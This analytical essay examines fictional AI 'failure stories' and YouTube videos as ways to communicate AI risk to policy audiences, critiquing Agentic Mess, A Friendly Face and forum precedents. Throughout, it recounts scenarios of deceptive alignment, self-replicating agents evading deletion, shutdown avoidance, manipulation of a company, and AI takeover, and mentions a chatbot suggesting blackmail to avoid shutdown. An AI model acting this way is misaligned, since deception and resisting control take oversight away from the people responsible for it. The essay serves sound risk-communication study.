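# Failure stories and AI-narrated video as ways of communicating AI risk to policy audiences

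## What a failure story is and whom it is meant to reach

A failure story is a fictional, step-by-step account of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. It is meant to illustrate a risk, not to predict what will happen. The genre developed from about 2019 on the web forums LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, where researchers and amateurs discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The first authors wrote mainly for one another, but later ones wanted to reach the general public, journalists and policy audiences (legislators, their staff, ministers and officials). Some moved to video, including von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues (2023), who also released *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* on YouTube with an AI voice as narrator.

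### Neighbouring forms

A scenario is any described course of future events. Failure stories and forecasts in story form are both scenarios, and readers easily confuse them because both can have companies, dates and a plot. They differ in what the author claims. The summary of AI 2027 (2025) that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum calls the scenario a "best guess", so a reader may fairly hold its dates against its authors. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, tells a story of catastrophe but concedes that any precise vision of one "will necessarily be highly unlikely", so a critic who disproves one step of his plot has not refuted him. However, nobody can score such a story for accuracy afterwards, so it gives outsiders no way to learn whether its author judges these matters well.

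Participants in a wargame play governments and companies, and their decisions determine what happens, which may surprise the organisers. In a failure story, the author decides what everyone does, including the people who fail to stop the AI.

An abstract argument has no plot. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues from numbered premises that a reader can accept or reject separately. The first is that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build systems that make and carry out plans, and that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. A threat model falls between an argument and a story. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, defines it as a rigorous exploration of particular mechanisms by which AI could lead to catastrophe. A failure story shows such a mechanism at work in one invented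 case, rather than describing it in general terms as a threat model does.

Reports of real incidents are a further category because readers can ask for the logs, but the distinction blurs in practice. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), some videos backed by AI safety groups show existing systems behaving unexpectedly rather than presenting dire forecasts. Fiction about AI for officials does not always end in disaster either. *Telling Stories*, by Calo, Friedman and colleagues, offers policymakers and others 19 short stories about what AI may do to love, justice, language and trust.

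### The ideas the stories dramatise

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. It need not look like a revolt. Christiano imagines armies and government offices that have automated so much of their work that one day a commander who still holds the rank gives an order and nothing carries it out. Any attempt to fix this has to go through the same automated systems and may fail in the same way.

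Deceptive alignment is when an AI system behaves as its developers want during testing while pursuing another aim. It could arise because developers train a model in many small steps, keeping the changes that raise its score. A model with the intended aim would score well, but so would a model with another aim if it understood that good scores lead to deployment and that deployment brings influence. Developers cannot distinguish the two by their scores, and punishing suspicious behaviour may simply favour models that hide it better. Christiano, who writes of "influence-seeking" systems, says he does not know how often training would produce one. He also sees a reason for hope. Because training makes small changes to models that already do well, it might settle on roughly the right aims before any model is sophisticated enough to fake them.

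The third idea explains why a machine with a harmless goal might become dangerous. Money, computing power and freedom from interruption are useful for almost any goal, whether it is proving theorems or selling shoes. A capable planner therefore has a reason to gather them even if nobody designed it to seek power. It also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then no longer pursue its goal. Researchers call these aims instrumental. They also create a motive for deception, because a system that could achieve more later, with more resources, does best to behave well now.

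### Why the risk is hard to convey

No worldwide loss of control to AI has happened, so nobody can show people one in the way a campaigner against unsafe cars can show them a wreck. Christiano doubts that a clear warning will come first. He argues that if engineers are good at catching small failures, society may see no medium-sized ones before the large one.

The victims are also statistical. They are an estimated number of people, perhaps everybody, and none of them can be identified yet. A listener has to follow several steps about goals and training, and then care about a conclusion that may well be improbable. Caring is reasonable, because the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In ordinary conversation, however, people tend to stop discussing a risk once someone calls it unlikely.

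Wilson, who wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum about trying to persuade friends and family, often got the reply that people always fear new technology will bring catastrophe, and it never does. Wilson grants that there have been many such scares. The reply is hard to answer with more theory, because it rests on real cases and the theory has none of its own.

A story can at least supply an imaginary case, but the early failure stories made little use of this. They have few characters and almost no named victims, because their writers had a different aim.

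### The forum genre, 2019 to 2022

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posted *What failure looks like* on 17 March 2019. It describes how people could lose control gradually, as institutions hand decisions to systems that pursue easily measured goals such as higher profit or less reported crime, and then lose what control remains suddenly, when influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. He wrote it to correct the common image of a malicious machine that takes its creators by surprise.

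Two more stories followed in the spring of 2021. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) uses a "production web" of automated companies to show how competition could push people out of the economy and eventually drive them extinct, without any single machine or person being to blame. ("Multipolar" means involving many powerful actors.) In one of his three versions, software replaces managers first; in another, it replaces engineers first; in the third, banks keep up with the automated companies instead of falling behind. All three end the same way, which supports his point that fixing one company or one AI system would not prevent the outcome.

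Critch's post reminded Christiano of a draft he had written some months before. His *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) illustrates how machines that have learned to prevent any report of trouble could end up seizing the sensors and leaving the trouble in place. "Outer" alignment concerns whether the objective that developers train for is the right one, not whether the system adopts it. In the story, alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than Christiano expected, and he put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

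*What 2026 looks like*, published on 6 August 2021, fits the genre only loosely, because it contains no catastrophe and was written as a forecast. Kokotajlo (2021), then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, illustrates how AI-driven propaganda and censorship could split the internet into hostile territories while the systems' visible errors stay too silly to alarm anyone. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023, and continued year by year. "Most stories are written backwards", he complained, from an ending the author has already picked.

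Because Kokotajlo attached years to his predictions, others could check them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives him extremely high marks but lists some misses. American limits on chip exports to China and an AI that beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy both arrived earlier than he predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda did not materialise. The blog's author is a friendly judge, having worked with Kokotajlo on AI 2027. The propaganda miss is significant because so much of Kokotajlo's post is about propaganda.

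Kokotajlo wrote it for an online workshop held in June 2021 by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Participants drafted plausible future histories, or "vignettes", criticized the implausible parts of one another's drafts ("Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?") and revised. The invitation did not require literary merit. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) gives the aim as checking whether abstract views about the future, including safe outcomes, have plausible concrete versions, and the collection shows how widely those versions vary. A companion list, AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021), separates vignettes from other futurist writing and mainstream entertainment.

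*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a 2022 story by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, comes closest to ordinary fiction and includes jokes. It illustrates how a routine training run that uses only known kinds of technique could produce a system that steals money and buys computing power within a week, solely to increase its reward. Gwern labels it a fictional short story at the top of the page. The forum version began as a reply in a discussion thread.

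These authors wrote to improve their own thinking or their colleagues', except for Gwern, who hoped to stretch readers' imaginations. Critch named researchers and institutions concerned with existential risk as his audience. Kokotajlo wanted a collection for strategy discussions. None of them tried to persuade a minister, so any success their stories had among specialists is weak evidence of how a minister would respond.

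### The dispute over telling stories at all

Part of the same community had distrusted fiction long before. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) objected to people who answered any mention of advanced AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He complained mainly that "stories don't use probability distributions". A character may be ignorant, but the author can never write "I don't know" and must choose one path through the future and fill in the details. People then refer to all those details by a short label, as if they were a single claim. Fiction can also do harm without creating a false belief, because someone who starts from *The Matrix* asks who will win the war between people and machines and never asks what kinds of machine mind are possible.

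Researchers have had more mundane reasons for staying with theory. A concrete, detailed story takes a long time to write and is almost certainly wrong somewhere. A reader with the right background will spot the mistake at once and may hold it against the whole position. Many researchers have also been unsure what anyone would do with such a story.

Kokotajlo's forward method and the AI Impacts workshop address some of this. Writing from past to future means the writer doesn't start with a chosen ending. A large collection of vignettes can, to a small extent, stand in for a probability distribution, although each reader still reads one story at a time.

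Defenders of stories argue that people think in stories and use them to imagine future dangers, so a story can introduce a possibility without being accurate in every detail. They add that films and novels about nuclear war and asteroids probably had more influence than think-tank reports, though this is a guess rather than a measurement.

To some extent the two camps are answering different questions, since Yudkowsky asks what a story can prove and the defenders ask what it can communicate. But his objection still applies when the reader is a legislator. If a legislator remembers Gwern's plot and begins by asking whether a program could really exploit a bug in a cryptocurrency to create coins for itself, the story has determined the question, just as a film might have.

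By 2024 the demand for stories was coming from readers. On 25 November of that year clifford.banes (2024), in *Seeking Tangible Examples of AI Catastrophes*, asked the Effective Altruism Forum for accounts of about 500 words each that a journalist could use in *The New York Times*, Vox or Fox News. Each was to cover four points:

- what people built the AI to do, and why releasing it seemed worth the risk;
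- how its aims went wrong, and what harm followed;
- how it acted on the physical world, and why nobody could stop it;
- why even thoughtful designers failed to foresee the problem.

The AI had to be powerful but limited, so that readers who doubt that machines will ever match people in every area would still find it believable. clifford.banes thought existing introductions by well-known safety organisations were not succinct, tangible or compelling enough, and called the lack of vivid examples a major barrier to caring about the issue. clifford.banes based this view on conversations with colleagues, friends and family, so it is a reasonable hunch. One commenter rejected the whole exercise, arguing that most of the probability of catastrophe lies in events that make no clear story. The commenter cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom on good-story bias, the habit of overrating the likelihood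 of futures with a good plot.

Journalists already had plenty of stories about AI doom. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a June 2023 *TIME* cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY" and headlines about evil robots, with the complaint that strict AI bills soon followed. The 2024 request asked for an explanation of how AI could cause a catastrophe, which such coverage lacked. Others have approached newsrooms without using fiction. FAR.AI's *When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* (2025) describes a day in Washington when journalists, editors and safety researchers discussed how to report on AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks.

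### Four outcomes

A failure story that reaches a voter or a legislator's aide may have any of four effects. It may raise concern, meaning that the person worries about the risk. It may give understanding of how the risk arises. It may win policy support, meaning that the person favours a particular measure. Or it may gain policy attention, meaning that an official gives time or action to the matter. People who speak of a story's "impact" often treat these as one effect, but each can occur without the next in ordinary circumstances.

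A viewer can come away frightened of robot armies, the wrong thing to worry about, without understanding why a good test score might mislead. A reader can also understand a story and become less concerned. Someone who follows every step of the theft in Gwern's story may decide that the cryptocurrency's designers should fix their code, and feel calmer than before.

Even readers who understand a risk and are concerned about it may not support a measure to address it. In Christiano's second story, people are scared, and for a time they know enough to shut the automated economy down, but they don't, because stopping alone would leave them militarily irrelevant beside China. A real reader might reason the same way, or might distrust the government that would enforce the measure.

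People can also support AI safety policies without sharing the fears behind them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that labour unions, a conservative think tank and figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders endorsed a declaration of AI policy priorities, including keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. The newspaper notes that these allies do not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. Their endorsement of these principles is therefore poor evidence that anyone had convinced them that humans will lose control of AI.

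Policy attention differs from worry, comprehension and approval in who can give it and how an observer would detect it. A questionnaire can record those three within minutes of someone finishing the story. Policy attention shows up in meetings, hearings and draft amendments, perhaps months later. It also competes with officials' other work, so a minister may be worried, well informed and in favour of a bill and still spend the week on the budget.

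## How the two AI Safety Camp stories were written

In the spring of 2023, a small team at AI Safety Camp wrote two failure stories. The camp is an online programme in which volunteers spend a few months on a research question. Unlike most earlier authors, the team wanted to make more people aware of AI risk. It documented its work unusually well, from a survey of possible disasters to a change it made after a reader's comment.

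### The project

Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who has written more than 50 books under the pen name Karl Olsberg, led the team. His first novel, *Das System* (2007), was a bestseller about an AI that gets out of control. In a forum post announcing a later novel, *Virtua*, he admitted that in 2007 he had no idea how this could really happen. He took part in the camp in 2022, came to expect human-level AI much sooner than before, and offered to lead a project on "realistic and detailed failure stories" at the next camp. He later told a reader that accounts of how the films *WarGames* and *The Day After* changed Ronald Reagan's mind had partly inspired the project.

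Von Wendt blogs and makes videos about AI risk in German, and in a published conversation between him and Heil, the interviewer introduces von Wendt as an activist as well as a writer, so he was not a neutral investigator.

In *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023* (2023), the organisers asked participants for at least ten hours a week between 4 March and 18 June and could not yet promise to pay them. The Alignment Forum version lists the storytelling project under public policy and communication, next to one on regulating high-risk AI. The regulation team drafted text for the technical standards that were to accompany the European Union's AI Act, and its leader sat on the committee writing them, so its work had an obvious recipient. The storytellers had no such recipient and no stated audience, only the general aim of creating awareness. *Uncontrollable AI as an existential risk*, a forum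 essay on the same theme, does include politicians and other decision-makers among its intended readers, with particular attention to Germany and the EU.

The team began with earlier failure stories and other people's attempts to classify the risks. It listed criteria by which scenarios differ, filled a table with examples, and drew a map of how people could lose control. The team then chose two of the many possible failures to write out in detail, according to *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, a summary from September 2023. Von Wendt and colleagues published the first story, *Agentic Mess*, on 6 June. Von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues (2023) published the second, *A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)*, on 20 June, two days after the camp ended.

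### The map

O'Connell, Ishan, von Wendt and colleagues (2023), in *Paths to failure*, present the map as preliminary and probably incomplete. They assume that a sufficiently advanced AI would probably be uncontrollable, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop it. Skill at hacking or manipulating people might be enough, even if the AI could not match people at most tasks. They also assume that developers will be able to build such a system before they know how to give it a provably beneficial goal.

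Their last assumption is that this would probably end in catastrophe, because far more possible states of the world are bad for people than good. This is the weakest of the four assumptions, because developers do not pick an AI's goals at random, so the number of bad outcomes is little evidence of how likely a trained system is to pursue one. The map doesn't depend much on this assumption, since the team follows each path only to the point where people lose control. They reason that what happens afterwards would depend on the goal the AI started with.

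They sort scenarios by who is acting and by how many powerful actors there are. The actor may be an AI working on its own or what they call a man-machine system, meaning people and AI regularly working together towards a goal, such as a corporation maximising its shareholders' returns. Several programs count as a single AI if they all pursue the same goal. Combining the two criteria gives four situations:

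- **Many man-machine systems.** This is how the team saw the world in 2023, with no immediate threat to humanity's existence.
- **Many autonomous AIs.** They take over more and more decisions until society breaks down, as in the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.
- **One man-machine system.** A company or state uses AI to rule the world and imposes its values on everyone, with a result like Orwell's *1984*.
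- **One autonomous AI.** A single system with the wrong goal controls the future and probably destroys humanity.

The team believes the first three are unstable and tend to turn into the fourth. They call this the singleton attractor hypothesis, where a singleton is one agent that dominates everything else. If rival AIs can improve themselves at different speeds, the fastest pulls ahead and soon has nothing to gain from cooperating with the others. If one company is ahead from the start, its leaders rely on their AI more and more until they are figureheads. The team calls this "takeover from within".

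The claim about cooperation is too strong. A party that is better at everything can still gain by leaving some work to a weaker partner, since its time and resources are limited. Economists call this comparative advantage. A dominant AI might prefer to seize the partner's computers, but then the argument depends on how easily it could do so. The team also cites *Homo sapiens*, which it says exterminated all other hominids, but that is a single case.

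Under the hypothesis, every path leads to the same place, so an author can choose any opening and already knows the ending. Both camp stories end with one dominant AI. Kokotajlo had complained in 2021 about stories that authors write backwards from an ending, and a team that holds this hypothesis is likely to do that even if it writes the scenes in order.

The more detailed version of the map shows the steps between these situations. In one half, people remain more or less in control at first. They automate technical progress, understand their technology less and less, and come to depend on it, until society breaks down gradually, as Christiano described. Alternatively, one organisation gets far enough ahead to dominate the others, and its AI gradually takes over from its managers.

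The other half starts with a docile AI, such as a language model that only answers questions. Developers give it tools for acting in the world, and as it becomes more capable it acquires what the team calls strategic awareness. This means it takes into account that it is itself part of the future it is planning, which gives it a reason to protect and improve itself. It doesn't have to be conscious to do this. If several such AIs exist, they may fight, and the fighting alone could wreck the infrastructure that supply chains depend on.

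The team adds accidents as a separate path, which neither story follows. For instance, an AI running a hacking attack might destroy most networked equipment even though it was obedient throughout.

### From a path to a plot

A path on the map is a series of conditions, such as "docile AI" or "AI war", with no people in it. To turn it into a plot, the writers had to add someone who takes each step, give that person a reason that seemed good at the time, and explain why those who saw the danger failed to stop it.

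*Agentic Mess* starts with the docile language model. Hobbyists and small groups in the open-source movement give it tools and publish their code for anyone to use. On the map, an AI begins to seek power once it has strategic awareness, but in the story, power-seeking comes largely from a process like natural selection, in which the copies that are hardest to remove survive.

*A Friendly Face* starts in the half of the map where people are still in charge, with one company overtaking its rivals. One chapter is titled "Takeover from within". The team combined this path with deceptive alignment, which gives the company's staff something to argue about.

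### *Agentic Mess*

The plot is a chain of seven links. The story ends with a list of three assumptions, described as "by no means certain", that cover only part of the chain.

| What happens | What has to be true | Do the authors state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source developers build thousands of specialised AI agents, which begin to pass tasks to one another. | Such agents work well enough to become a major movement. | Yes. They concede that early agents may disappoint users, which would make the story implausible. |
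| One group builds an agent that rewrites its own scripts to raise its test scores, and connects it to the network. | An agent can keep improving in this way without anyone retraining the language models behind it. | Yes. They call their view of how far this could go unsupported speculation. |
| The agent copies itself, although its developers tried to prevent this, and copies reach other people's servers. | The agent can overcome the restriction, and nobody is watching closely when it does. | Partly. They list self-replication as speculative but not the developers' inattention. |
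| People delete many copies. The ones that escape keep spreading and become harder to find. | Copies differ, pass on their differences, and adapt faster than the defenders. | No. The narrator compares them to bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics. |
| Copies fight over computing power. Online services, finance and supply chains fail. | No leading company has already built an AI able to stop them, and governments cannot coordinate. | They state the first. The second is only an event in the plot. |
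| One agent offers to restore order. Desperate people accept, and it ends up controlling most technical infrastructure. | A program short of general human-level ability can manage a recovery and win people's trust. | No. |
| The agent still wants a higher test score, and humanity dies out after the story ends. | An AI with this aim would eventually remove people. | They say that they believe it, without arguing for it. |

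All three stated assumptions concern technology or the AI industry, while most of the unstated ones concern what people and governments would do. The authors therefore flag the steps that a minister's adviser is least able to judge and leave out those that the adviser knows something about. An official who has worked on emergency planning may well ask why, after weeks of blackouts and empty shops, no government tries to run the recovery without the agent's help. The narrator mentions slow regulators and poor coordination only briefly.

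One of the story's strengths is that the agent never becomes malicious. Its developers want high scores on tests such as chess and mathematics, and it first copies itself because several copies can share the work. At the end it claims to want the best future for humanity. Most people believe it, but the original developers say it is probably lying and still wants the score. This clearly conveys the idea of instrumental aims, even to readers who don't know the term.

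### *A Friendly Face*

The second story takes place in 2026, three years after its publication. MegaAI, a leading company, has a model that beats the average person on every accepted test of intelligence. The company turns it into a personal assistant called Friendlyface. During training, three other AIs judge each decision by whether it is lawful, whether it is healthy for the user, and whether the user would approve in hindsight. The finished assistant asks for permission before it acts. The story explicitly assumes that language models can reach human level by growing larger, with no major obstacle and with roughly the hardware and data already available.

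MegaAI's safety team tries to provoke harmful behaviour and finds none. It declares the system unsafe anyway, because a deceptively aligned model would pass the same tests. The plot now requires that Friendlyface acquired a different aim in training and that no available method can reveal it. The authors list neither requirement, although deceptive alignment is the main idea of the story. Their characters explain why a hidden aim is possible, but nobody explains why it is likely or estimates how often it would occur.

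Rumours of a rival product and the success of a free open-source assistant then put pressure on the managers. The managers give the safety team four more weeks but will cancel the launch only if the team proves that the AI is deceptive. The team works weekends but cannot prove it. Its leader resigns and warns the press, and a lawsuit fails because MegaAI has obeyed every consumer protection law. The paper lists two conditions for this step, that no effective regulation exists before human-level AI arrives and that companies neither pause nor restrain themselves.

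This scene is probably the most useful one for legislators, because they can follow it without knowing how a neural network learns. MegaAI's managers put the burden of proof on the people who want to wait, and they release the assistant because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Drug regulators normally put that burden on the manufacturer, who must show that a drug is safe before selling it.

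Friendlyface is a great success. Users report better health and happier marriages, and the competing assistant is so clumsy that MegaAI brings Friendlyface's general release forward. Rivals then lose data and senior staff in suspicious ways, and the company fires its new head of safety over documents that surface at a suspiciously convenient time. At a mountain retreat where electronic devices are banned, the finance chief confesses that Friendlyface writes her emails and that she sends them without always knowing who they are going to. A year after the launch, the directors are following "suggestions" from Friendlyface that read like orders.

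By then government officials are worried too, but they value the economic and military benefits and would rather see this power in the United States than in China. They try to introduce oversight, but lobbying and lawsuits delay it. The authors' assumption about regulation covers only the period before human-level AI, so the state's later failure is a separate, unlisted link in the story. The managers' failure to act on what they admit to one another in the mountains is another. The authors say that they drastically simplified the discussions inside and outside the company, and that a more realistic version would not necessarily end differently.

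### What the authors disclosed and what they left out

Both stories end with the same short note, followed by the list of assumptions. The note describes each story as an example of how an AI could get out of control under certain circumstances and "not meant to be a prediction of future events". The list partly addresses Yudkowsky's complaint that stories contain no probabilities, since readers learn from it that some steps are doubtful, though not how doubtful.

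However, someone who stops halfway never sees the note, and the opening of *Agentic Mess* makes this a problem. It describes real products, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, in the present tense and includes a phrase credited to Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The invented events follow in the same tone, so a reader who doesn't know the field cannot tell where the reporting ends. The only clue is the phrase "A Failure Story" in the title. Stuart Armstrong commented on the forum that the text should be labelled as fiction or illustration from the start. He was right, particularly if the text is also meant for readers who, unlike the forum's members, don't know the genre.

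The authors say they left out or simplified technical details to make the stories easier to read, and they do not mention security as a reason. *Agentic Mess* still includes a diagram of the agent and several paragraphs on how it sends requests to a language model and acts on the replies. A programmer could use these to judge whether the idea is plausible, but most other readers would probably skip them.

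After some discussion, the team decided to leave the ending relatively open and not to describe "in gruesome detail" how the AI kills everyone. In the closing notes, they nevertheless say they expect humanity, and probably most other life, to be wiped out.

Several readers of *A Friendly Face* disliked its ending. One thought the story stopped too soon and wanted another paragraph. Another said he could not decide whether the outcome was bad without knowing the AI's actual goal. A third accepted that people would lose power but saw no reason why they had to die, and said that a plain statement of how it happened would be more realistic and need not be gruesome. Von Wendt replied that the team had not wanted to put readers off. He expected a superintelligent AI to turn the Earth into computing equipment, whatever its goal, but the team had not discussed this thoroughly enough to include it.

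Leaving out a claim that the team had not examined was honest, but it meant that readers had to take the authors' word for the final step, from loss of control to extinction. *Agentic Mess*, which describes blackouts and empty supermarkets, partly provides the account of physical harm that clifford.banes later requested in *Seeking Tangible Examples of AI Catastrophes*. *A Friendly Face* mentions staged accidents that kill a few opponents, but neither story explains how everyone else dies.

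### Forum comments as review

Unlike the participants in the AI Impacts workshop, the camp team received its best-documented criticism after publication, from whoever happened to read the posts.

Kokotajlo commented on both stories. He liked *Agentic Mess* and called its plot "not completely implausible", but he expected the most capable systems to come from the big laboratories and thought the open-source models of the time were not clever enough to start such a self-improving network. Von Wendt agreed. He said the team had chosen this path because few people had described it and because it showed that open-source AI could be dangerous too, not because it was the most likely. He promised that the next story would be more "mainstream". Kokotajlo's objection was to the premise, so small edits could not have answered it.

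He found *A Friendly Face* more realistic and thought a takeover by persuasion much more likely than most people do. His main criticism was that the story neglected hacking and the use of AI to speed up AI research, which implied that neither mattered. He suggested adding some paragraphs that showed Friendlyface as a series of models, each doing more of the work of building the next. The authors added a few lines of dialogue to the retreat scene and credited him at the top of the post. In the current version, the technology chief calls Friendlyface an ordinary model "with some tweaks", and the finance chief answers that earlier versions of Friendlyface developed some of those tweaks. These are very likely the added lines. They make an expert's point through a quarrel that any reader can follow, but they are much less than he asked for.

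Elsewhere in the comments, one reader argued that alignment research would advance along with the AIs, and that people might need to align only a slightly superhuman system, which would then help to align its successor. Von Wendt was unsure, since more capable systems may also be harder to inspect. This matters to the story because its plot requires MegaAI's tools for looking inside the model to lag behind the model itself.

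The stories received little peer review this way. *Agentic Mess* drew five comments on LessWrong, including the authors' replies. Readers there vote posts up or down, and according to the count beneath a copy of *Paths to failure*, they gave *A Friendly Face* 65 points and *Agentic Mess* 46. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *A Friendly Face* got 22 and *Agentic Mess* 30. LessWrong's *AI Risk Concrete Stories* page shows 410 points for Gwern's story and 285 for Critch's. Votes partly reflect an author's reputation, so these figures don't prove that the camp stories were worse, but the camp stories drew little attention even among people already interested in the subject. We can't tell from the comments whether a newcomer understood the plot, because the commenters who discussed it in detail already knew the arguments behind it.

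### A plot readers can follow and a mechanism experts accept

Kokotajlo's suggestion shows why it is hard to make a story both realistic and memorable. A series of models that do more and more of their own development is a better account of how AI might advance, but a single assistant with a name and a friendly manner is easier to remember. A LessWrong reader made a similar observation about von Wendt's novel *Virtua*, saying that having one named character stand for all alignment researchers made sense, "even if not realistic". In *A Friendly Face*, the managers have only job titles, and a handful of them make all the decisions.

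The same conflict appears within a single scene. A member of the safety team explains deceptive alignment to the compliance officer in a long speech full of technical terms such as "mesa optimizer". The officer asks whether it is like a teenage daughter who behaves nicely only while her parent is watching, and the team member says yes, in a way. The speech is for readers who know the research, while everyone else will remember the daughter. The comparison captures good behaviour under observation but doesn't explain why training would produce such a system, which is the part specialists argue about.

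Authors also have to decide how competent the human characters should be. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a later forum post, objects that most stories about superintelligent AI (ASI) assume fairly capable defenders. It argues that writers make the defenders sensible to persuade sceptics who think sensible people would prevent a takeover, and then need an extremely clever AI to defeat those defenders. The post instead points to real blunders, such as a programming error at OpenAI that reversed a model's reward. Training then pushed the model towards the most sexually explicit text possible, and the staff noticed only when the run had finished because they had been asleep.

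*A Friendly Face* fits this criticism well. MegaAI has the largest safety team in the industry and uses every known test, so a reader cannot object that the company should have been more careful. But the reader has to accept that an AI could fool all of those experts for more than a year. *Agentic Mess* is closer to what the post recommends. Its developers consider most warnings exaggerated, leave their agent running and check on it only occasionally. This is easy to believe of a small volunteer project, but a sceptical official could conclude that better supervision would solve the problem.

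A story about careless people still needs a capable AI. One commenter on the post pointed out that if AI never becomes superintelligent, a disaster that kills everyone is much less likely, and a smaller one might damage enough chip factories and laboratories to halt further development. A writer whose story leads from believable mistakes to human extinction therefore still has to explain how a fairly ordinary system could cause it.

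## Publishing on forums and on video: who is reached

The AI Safety Camp team released *Agentic Mess* as a forum post and a YouTube film. A forum post has few readers, but many of them know the subject and will argue with the author. YouTube's recommendation system can show a film to millions of strangers, selected largely by predicting what they will click on and keep watching.

### What an author gets from a forum

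One Effective Altruism Forum reader, who had studied both evolution and AI, had always assumed that an AI must be clever to be dangerous until reading *Agentic Mess*. The same reader questioned whether copies could multiply out of control, since each would have to run separately from the program that started it, and there seemed to be no commercial reason to build agents that way. Von Wendt was not sure he had understood, and explained that many copies could share one language model, which answered a related question but not the one asked. The doubt remains unresolved on the forum, where anyone who reads the story can see it.

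The thread under *A Friendly Face*, von Wendt and colleagues' second story, is longer and more technical. One reader imagined a chain of AIs, each aligning a slightly more capable successor. Another objected that small errors in the AIs' values become a large problem when they compound. The first reader replied, using made-up figures, that if each successor were 50% more capable, capability would grow about 430,000-fold in 32 steps, while the errors might add up to only a few per cent. This exchange is useful to a specialist, but a legislator's aide would probably stop reading long before reaching it.

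The stories' modest scores on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum don't measure how many people read them. Most readers never vote, and on both sites the votes of established members can count for more. The posts link to the film of *Agentic Mess* but don't give its view count, so they don't show whether it reached anyone beyond the forums. One of the five comments on von Wendt and colleagues' LessWrong post mentions the film. The commenter loved it and proposed the story for AI Impacts' collection.

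### AI in Context

Much better figures exist for AI in Context, a YouTube channel started in 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit known for its career advice, and presented by Aric Floyd, a former actor. The channel's first long film, *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), retells the AI 2027 scenario. The second covers a real event from July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler for hours and called itself MechaHitler. The team had hoped the first film would get 15,000 to 50,000 views. 80,000 Hours announced in 2026 that it had passed 10 million views and the second film 3 million.

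The costs and audience figures below come from 80,000 Hours' retrospective, which the head of the video team posted on Christmas Eve 2025.

| | AI 2027 film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Production time | 9 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
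| Cost per hour watched | about $0.11 | about $0.40 |
| Comments | 35,000 | 14,500 |

Watch time averages a little over nine minutes per view for each film, so many people who count as viewers of the AI 2027 film never saw how the scenario ends.

Most of the work went into the script and the editing. Filming took about three days, while writing took three to four weeks and remained the bottleneck. The team looks for stories it can use to explain technical points, as the transcript 80,000 Hours published with *MechaHitler* shows. After a short introduction, the first chapter begins late on a Monday evening, when an unnamed engineer accidentally changes the live code that controls Grok, and nobody notices. Once viewers want to know what went wrong, Floyd pauses the story to explain how companies train a chatbot and what a system prompt is (the company's standing instructions to the chatbot).

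According to 80,000 Hours' *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, the team wrote down three questions before releasing the second film: whether production value matters, whether story matters, and whether 35 to 40 minutes is a good length. The team also expected far fewer views than the first film got. The second film did well, but it had all of these features, so its success can't show which of them mattered. The topic may also explain much of the first film's success. A BBC World Service video about AI 2027 was also an unusual hit for its channel, and the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan's video on the scenario did about eight times as well as her average.

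### How a video finds its viewers

80,000 Hours announced the first film in a newsletter to 500,000 people, but the share of people who clicked on it rose later, when viewers were coming through YouTube itself. Only 4% of the film's traffic came from outside YouTube, and only 1.1% of the second film's did. The team called it crucial to keep testing titles and thumbnails against one another after release.

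A video's title can affect its reach more than its content does. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel Species, made a video about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped, so he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder" because people were more likely to click on it. The new title was based on a real detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video went on to get 10 million views, Spartz told The Philadelphia Inquirer for *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

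An organisation without an audience can pay to reach someone else's. ControlAI, a British group that campaigns on AI risk, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored on SciShow, a popular science series, got 1.8 million. But a presenter may not share the sponsor's views. The SciShow host, Hank Green, says he leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us".

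A film is harder to correct than a written story. *A Friendly Face* gained a few lines of dialogue after Kokotajlo criticised it, written the same way as the rest. Changing a filmed scene means recording again, so 80,000 Hours collects criticism before launch. Technical advisers check the film, and a single round of editing can produce more than 200 comments. After launch, viewers wrote tens of thousands of comments, which the team could only sort into types. Some called the AI 2027 film too speculative or alarmist, and others disliked its treatment of the rivalry between the United States and China. Some viewers of the second film complained that it was too hard on Musk, and others that it was too soft.

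### From one scenario to a whole argument

Matt Reardon, a critic of the AI 2027 film, said it made no argument. The 80,000 Hours team came to a similar view of its first two films, writing that it had been "circling around the central message" and wanted, at least once, to present a complete case for expecting people to lose control of AI.

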